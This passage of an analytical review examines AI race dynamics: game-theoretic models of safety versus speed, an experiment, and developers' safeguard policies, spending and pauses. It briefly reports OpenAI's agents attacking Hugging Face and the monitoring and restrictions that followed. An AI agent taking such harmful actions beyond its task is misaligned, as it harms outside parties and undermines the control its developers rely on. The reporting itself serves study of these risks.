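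Restraint by the leader can even increase total risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country with a racing follower and finds that two limits on the leader's development, one of them a monthly ceiling on risk, make the leader's AI safer but raise the chance of catastrophe worldwide. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly argues that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

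On the other hand, careful work by one developer may make its rivals safer. Grace built a spreadsheet model to test this. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into capability. The other developer does best to put all its effort into safety, even though this gives up a 50% chance of winning. Half of the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival, which makes losing fairly safe, and the developer prefers that to a dangerous win. Grace admits that such models are probably not very good, and the result depends on the rival using the safety work. A rival that can't get the research, or doesn't care about it, would be just as dangerous as before.

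The reply also treats the rival's decision as certain, but the better choice in a stag hunt depends on how likely the rival is to race. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of disaster, building is better if the other player is more than 20% likely to build. In the KU Leuven model, with equal countries and a penalty of 5 for losing control, racing is better only if the rival is at least 80% likely to race. The thresholds differ largely because losing the race is as bad as a disaster in Grace's game, whereas the loser in the KU Leuven model gets nothing.

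A Chinese company's plan to build superintelligence is weak evidence that China's government will race to build it whatever happens. Alibaba's chief executive announced such a plan in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. But Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis the same year, found that the Chinese leadership had not said clearly whether it wanted AI that could dominate other countries, and seemed mostly interested in particular uses of AI.

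Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no real rival is certain to race regardless of what the other country does, and that one country's restraint makes the other substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. They may be too optimistic about how much restraint achieves by itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one company slows down, its rivals only partly follow, and the industry is much less safe than it would be under a common rule.

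"They will race anyway" is therefore a fairly good argument against stopping alone when the rivals are close and second place is worth little, but a much weaker one against trying to stop together. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement would fail too, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would want to break the agreement, so it would need penalties strong enough to stop them. In a stag hunt, each side would want to break it only if it suspected the other, and the main difficulty would be giving each a way to check what the other was doing.

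## How much does competition itself add to speed and risk?

A developer without rivals would still have reasons to hurry, because a better model starts earning money as soon as it is finished. To find what competition adds, economists compare the speed rivals choose with the speed a single owner would choose or a common rule would set. Their answers range from nothing to most of the danger, depending largely on what they assume about the prize and whether rivals can see each other slow down.

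### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

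A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it also measures how much worse losing is than winning. Losing is as bad as a disaster when e = 1, and worth half as much as winning when e = 0.5.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and its AI is now more likely to fail in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Extra teams therefore make everyone less careful. With ten teams, each has only a one-in-ten chance of winning anyway, so it has little to lose by lowering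 its safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, a team that drops all its precautions gains an advantage equal to the most capable possible team's lead over the least capable.

| What the teams know | Two teams, second place worth nothing | Five teams, second place worth nothing | Two teams, second place worth half | Five teams, second place worth half |
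|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowing teams' abilities increases the risk in this model, because a team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate. When all abilities are public, the leading team is only as careful as it can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake it, so its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the share of first place's value that a team loses by coming second. With a lead of 0.3, its AI is 30% likely to work if second place is worth nothing, and 60% likely if second place is worth half as much as first.

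Extra teams can also reduce the risk, but only if ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows just its own ability. When μ is 5 and second place is worth half as much as winning, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### The same resources, more firms

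Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, start from a similar trade-off. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger part of its own on speed. The industry then reaches AGI sooner, and that AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

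Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda gave the familiar reason that the others will race anyway. This reason is stronger when there are many firms, because one firm's withdrawal changes less.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. With few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because each firm then has enough for both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry of two or three developers.

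### Firms that can watch each other

In both of these models, the firms can't respond to each other during the race, whereas real developers see some of what their rivals do and can change course. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, the follower keeps earning, so second place has some value.

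A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. What happens depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster would strike if the firms raced. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that neither firm would want to change on its own:

| Hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
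| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or restraint, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Restraint, but not all-out racing |

The middle range resembles the stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, and with future profits discounted at a rate of 3, each firm earns about 14% less if both race than if both keep pace with safety knowledge. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced too, so both firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants.

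Secrecy makes this worse, because a firm that breaks its promise to slow down can race undetected until its next release. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that it will keep. In the middle range, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. If the hazard in the example is 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, the delay can be at most about the time a racing firm would take to triple its profits against a rival that stood still. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

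*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), instead assumes that disaster can strike only while someone is pushing the frontier forward. It also assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 2% and carries a 1% risk of disaster. The firm continues because the gain is larger than the risk, and it wants to stop once the two percentages are equal. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point, because each knows that the last firm still developing would have no reason to continue.

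Competition may add nothing. If a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profits, two competing firms stop at the same point as a firm without rivals. That point may still be too far for everyone else, since the firms consider only their own profits.

The result depends on quick detection and on trust. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, this happens in every equilibrium. Faster detection can do some harm at first, because it gives each firm a reason to wait until the other has stopped.

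Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually raises the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it lowers it. The results differ because the models deal with different kinds of information. In the older model, teams learn how able their rivals are and then make a single choice. In the newer models, firms learn what their rivals are doing in time to respond. Developers can get the first kind of information from a benchmark ranking, and the second from an inspector who confirms that a training run has stopped.

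### Three reasons to hurry

Gan tries to measure how much each reason for racing contributes. In the scenario, three developers go through a takeoff, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe caused by any one developer ruins all three.

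When the developers race, each spends half its computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a single rule that maximises their joint profits, they spend only 0.06%, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. (Such a small share is enough to finish because their computing power doubles every six months.)

These figures describe a scenario for which Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The rule also calls for a longer delay than any government is likely to accept. If the end of the takeoff can be delayed by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

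To separate the reasons, Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, before a developer accepted it. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25% is enough. A racing developer needs a cut of 8.3%, for three reasons:

| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Addition to the required cut |
|---|---|
| Discounting: money is worth more when it comes sooner | 0.25% |
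| Harm to others: each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50% |
| The contest: arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5% |

The contest figure is the product of three numbers: the improvement in a developer's odds against a rival from each month of head start (about 7.5%), the number of rivals (two), and the prize's share of the industry's value (half). A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

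Gan assumed that developers spend half their computing power on capability research, calculated that discounting and harm to others couldn't explain that much, and set the strength of the contest to explain the rest. The 7.5% therefore depends on his assumption, and it would be smaller if developers were racing less hard than he assumes. This doesn't show that the prize causes nine-tenths of the race.

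The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 6%. If developers first have to count all the harm they do, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm will hurry for a smaller prize. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead of 75%.

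All of this assumes that time makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing from an extra month, slowing down would only lengthen the period of danger, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require it. Where safety research is more productive than Gan assumes, developers race faster in response, which cancels 26–34% of the safety gain in most of his cases.

Gan also finds one way to end the race without imposing a speed limit. If every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open releases come late and leave much out, and foreign rivals would read them too, so the idea is more useful for showing what drives the race than as a plan.

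### Releasing a product too early, or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the release of AI products instead of their development. Two firms each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. If a released product is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe, and its maker pays for part of the damage and then withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half, but not all, of the market.

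For example, suppose two firms use the same technology, which is 80% likely to be safe. Supplying the whole market for a year earns 1 if the product is safe and loses 4.5 if it isn't, and a year of testing would reveal any fault. A firm that releases alone without testing expects to lose 0.1 in the first year (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5). But if its head start then gives it 70% of the market instead of 50%, its expected second-year earnings rise by 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), which more than covers the loss. Both firms therefore release without testing. They split the market, so neither gets a lead, and each expects to be 0.05 worse off than if both had tested.

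If the firm that released early would keep only 60% of the market, each firm would release early only if it expected the other to do the same. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

Competition can also make firms wait too long. When tests reveal little and the two technologies are alike, each firm would like the other to release first and show whether the product is safe. The firms may then release later than would be best for their joint profits. As the danger grows in this model, firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other. Eventually the risk is high enough that no firm would release early, with or without a rival.

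### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each volunteer played a company in a technology race. In every round, a Safe choice moved a player one step forward and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. An Unsafe choice also earned the player more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

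The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them. But winners could lose all their earnings from the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could each expect about 59 units in a race of average length.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe, from round 2 | Expected earnings if both players always chose Unsafe |
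|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's choice in the previous round. If the rival had chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing so were nearly twice as high.

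The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The paper shows in a chart that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but it doesn't give the two rates. In its statistical analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being further ahead seemed to make another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han turned to these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm the patterns.

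The experiment also can't show how much competition adds, because every player had a rival and no comparison group played alone for the same rewards. It didn't involve a shared hazard either, since a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. The tendency to copy a rival's risky choice is still informative, because the same tendency keeps two firms racing in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

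### Which results need a winner who takes everything?

In Gan's model every developer keeps a business, and the winner gets an extra prize on top. Changing the size of the prize therefore shows what happens as second place becomes more valuable:

| Value of second place compared with first | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 95% | 81% |
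| A quarter | 50% | 75% |
| Half | 8% | 49% |
| Any value, if speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 12% |

Making second place worth half as much as first cuts the risk by about a third, but leaves it more than eight times as high as under the common rule. A race can therefore be dangerous even if the winner doesn't take everything. The follower also keeps earning in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, and in the example of premature release, a 70% share of the market was enough to cause it. Even when speed earns no prize, developers ignore the harm they do to each other, so the risk in the last row of the table is twice the 6% under the common rule.

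The claim that firms will race at an expected loss depends more on the prize. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, firms do so because the winner takes nearly everything. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get a similar result in crowded markets, also assuming that firms see enormous value in being first. In the oldest model, two teams that know neither their own ability nor each other's take no risks once second place is worth half as much as first.

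In Gan's model, if second place were worth nine-tenths of first, as the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest, and nothing else changed, the chance of catastrophe would be between 12% and 33%. But developers would then use at most about 3% of their computing power for capability research. If they use far more than that, they must expect second place to be worth much less in the future than investors think it is now, or believe a short head start matters more than Gan assumes.

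The value of second place also affects how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if second place is worth less than a quarter of first. If it is worth more, they speed up slightly. When one developer slows to 0.06% in the main scenario, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. One developer acting alone achieves about 27% of what the common rule would.

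### Do more competitors raise the risk?

In most of the models, competition adds to speed and risk. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. It rises because each added developer gives the others another rival whose prize they might take, and leads each developer to take a smaller share of the harm into account. It levels off at four because the developers are by then using all the computing power they can for capability research.

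These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, developers may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises as their number increases to five. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leader's capability creates danger, so followers add no hazard of their own. That assumption fits poorly with accidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

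The number of developers also matters less if they can see each other stop. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* works for any number of developers, because each one that stops knows the rest will notice and follow, but only if all of them are willing to stop. If each rival is 95% likely to be willing, a developer with one rival can be 95% confident of stopping the race, but with four rivals it can be only 81% confident.

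The effect of a new competitor also depends on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety first can improve the outcome, partly because it encourages private firms to be more careful. By the same reasoning, a merger that removed the most cautious developer could make the race more dangerous, even with fewer competitors.

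## How have developers behaved under competitive pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published plans for a rival reaching AGI first or dropping its safeguards, and both have changed them. A company competing only for customers would have little reason to make such plans. Their spending, releases and pauses are further evidence of which race they think they are in, although a company's motives are usually harder to establish than its actions.

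### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

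OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Apple made no such promise to Microsoft when they competed over operating systems. The promise makes sense if the race is dangerous and OpenAI cares more about how AGI turns out than about who builds it. It also makes second place more valuable, because the runner-up joins a project it trusts. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way to align its incentives with a good outcome.

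But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to meet the Charter's conditions. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). Anthropic's best model was then slightly ahead of OpenAI's on the Intelligence Index, but OpenAI kept competing. It could argue that no rival met the conditions.

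OpenAI's newer principles, which its chief executive set out in April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), omit the Charter's promise to give up the race. Altman expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This would let OpenAI cooperate on a particular problem and then resume the race. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the company left the Charter in place.

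The day after Altman's principles appeared, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, changed their contract. Tech Trenches reported that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, which had been due to end once it reached AGI, now run through 2030 whatever progress it makes.

That month Altman also wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". His remedy was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described commercial competition as protection against concentrated power, but added that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. OpenAI's leaders describe something like a platform race among companies and something closer to an arms race among countries.

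### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out its rules for testing models for severe dangers and choosing safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm this, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI announced it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

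The condition about overall risk requires OpenAI to check the argument that "they will race anyway." If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model to design a weapon, weaker safeguards on OpenAI's model may add little danger, though this doesn't apply to accidents with OpenAI's own agents. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is a weaker limit, because if every developer had the same clause, all of them could lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

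Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with a smaller set of promises that Anthropic will keep whatever rivals do, and stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research.

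An appendix explains when Anthropic would still hold back. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Yes, until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
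| Every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | No, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| Rivals are close and at least one has weak safeguards | No |

The last row follows from the others and isn't in the appendix. It describes the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, since several developers have stayed within months of the leader. Anthropic's policy resembles the best strategy in a stag hunt, which is to hold back if the others do.

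In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who study AI governance, found that the old promise was less firm than many people had thought. The 2023 policy already had an exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

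Williams and Freund think the revision makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer it to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could force a pause. Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause even when the policy didn't require it to, and it kept the appendix in its July version.

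Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that AI companies had brought the race on themselves by stalling regulation (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). If they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, he argued, careful companies would have had less to fear from careless ones. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if Anthropic can't sustain caution on its own, it should press harder for rules that bind everyone.

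### Why do they spend so much?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%*. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total of up to $740 billion is about 80% more than in 2025, though some of this spending is unrelated to AI.

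Executives have defended this spending by saying that investing too little is worse than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made this argument to investors in July 2024, adding that data centres last a long time and that Google could find other uses for them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that the greater risk was building too slowly and being poorly positioned when superintelligence arrived.

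Neither argument depends on a rival gaining a lead that nobody could close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre costs $100 billion and earns a profit of $80 billion if demand is high. If demand is low, the company can recover $60 billion by putting the computers to other uses, so it loses $40 billion. Building then pays on average if the chance of high demand is above about 33%. If the computers had no other use, the chance would have to be above about 56%.

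How these companies earn money also favours the commercial explanation. Amazon plans to spend the most, yet it isn't one of the main frontier developers. It rents computers to other businesses, and Anthropic trains models on its chips, so Amazon can profit from AI whichever developer builds the best model. Fear of an uncatchable rival fits Zuckerberg's remark better than Pichai's, but even Zuckerberg described the loss mainly as missing out on new products and the value they would create.

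In *Our principles*, Altman gives a different reason for OpenAI buying huge amounts of computing power "while our revenue is relatively small". He writes that the company believes in a future of universal prosperity, which will need a great deal of cheap AI. This explains why the world might need more computers, but not why OpenAI should be the one to buy them, or why so soon. How a developer uses its computers would be better evidence of its motives than how many it buys. A developer that expected AI self-improvement to decide the race would keep more of them for research, even while paying customers were waiting.

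### The race to the top

Anthropic's account of how competition could make AI safer is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is workable and then relies on market forces to spread it. He doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

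Amodei can see that rivals change, but he is not well placed to know why. There is better evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's policies. Williams and Freund found that after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on those frameworks. Williams and Freund worry that other companies could now use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

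Amodei admits that although a leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards good practice, being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to balance these effects, and has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right.

In at least one well-documented case, a developer gave up business to keep limits on how its models were used. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI thus took business that Anthropic had turned away, as Amodei's critics would expect. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store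 charts in the following days, so some customers apparently rewarded the refusal. It isn't clear whether Anthropic lost money overall.

### Two criticisms of the leader

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in June 2026 that a company worried about self-improving AI should stop using its best model for frontier research but let everyone else use the model. In a thread reproduced by Willison (2026), Howard wrote that this would, by definition, stop the frontier from advancing, and that it would make power less concentrated. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite and of saying it would sabotage others who used its model for such research. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he argues that Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit its warnings.

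Anthropic does use its models in this way. Sullivan (2026) reports in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* that by August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development and helping with more than 90%. Howard's rule would still let the frontier advance, because a rival could use Claude to overtake Anthropic, like the follower in Whitfill's example. But it would narrow the gap between developers, which would weaken the argument that a careful company has to stay ahead.

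In November, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait delays each cycle of using one model to help develop the next, but Anthropic can still use its best model for research.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*.

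If Coxon is right, Anthropic's motive is closer to that of an arms race than to a wish for customers, because its staff fear that if the company comes second, a careless developer will control a dangerous technology. His account is informed, but he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. But he expected growing pressure to make companies cut corners, and he warned that people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify speed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe,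 according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Rivalry can also have causes that neither description includes. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times blames the deep split between the two companies for the race towards ever more powerful models (*Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, 2026). The companies' decisions alone can't confirm this view.

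### The August lull

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 and described how in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then gradually resumed the work. On 7 August it decided that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability, a level at which its own rules require safeguards during development as well as before release. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published the account on 18 August.

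OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, and said that the security work had seriously delayed its research. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

There is much less evidence that the whole industry slowed down. On 19 August, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", like a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. But a few quiet weeks can happen by chance, since, according to Sullivan, OpenAI was releasing a leading model only about every 51 days in the second half of the year.

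People also disagreed about why OpenAI had paused. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A reader in the online discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suggested instead that the reason was the company's weaker finances. That explanation is a guess, while the attack and the security work are documented.

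A quiet period ended in the first week of September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released new models on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. OpenAI's Sam Altman told CNBC that everyone was speeding up and that the burst was partly due to people returning from their summer holidays, according to *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at Notre Dame, thought developers were competing for customers' budgets and wanted to show they were keeping up. An analyst at the research firm Gartner said developers also time releases to influence investors.

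Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki called for "extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns", according to Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* Later that month, OpenAI released two cheaper models and halved its prices compared with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at about 40% less than its predecessor, according to Mint's *OpenAI & Anthropic Launch Cheaper AI Models Days After Urging Caution*.

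A cheaper version of an existing ability doesn't advance the frontier, so releasing one is less hypocritical than it looks. Sullivan found that Anthropic released a leading model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second, but that the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company. Frequent releases and price cuts are to be expected in a platform race and are compatible with slower training, although they also bring in money for the next model.

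On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. At the end of November, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if safety work was not far enough along. No particular incident prompted the decision.

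In its policy, Anthropic promised a delay only if it had a clear lead or its rivals were careful too. Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic was doing more than it had committed to. The six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead. But METR estimated that Anthropic was also improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

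Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day its six-week delay was announced, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news. But anyone who thought the delay could make Anthropic lose the race for good had a strong reason to sell.

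## Does calling it an arms race help to bring one about?

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he warned that people were using fear of China to justify speed. Researchers had this worry years before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of talking about an AI race as well as the risks of an actual one, such as less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

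Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now takes a stronger view, concluding that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Even if the story is false, it can become true if enough people act on it.

### From words to a race

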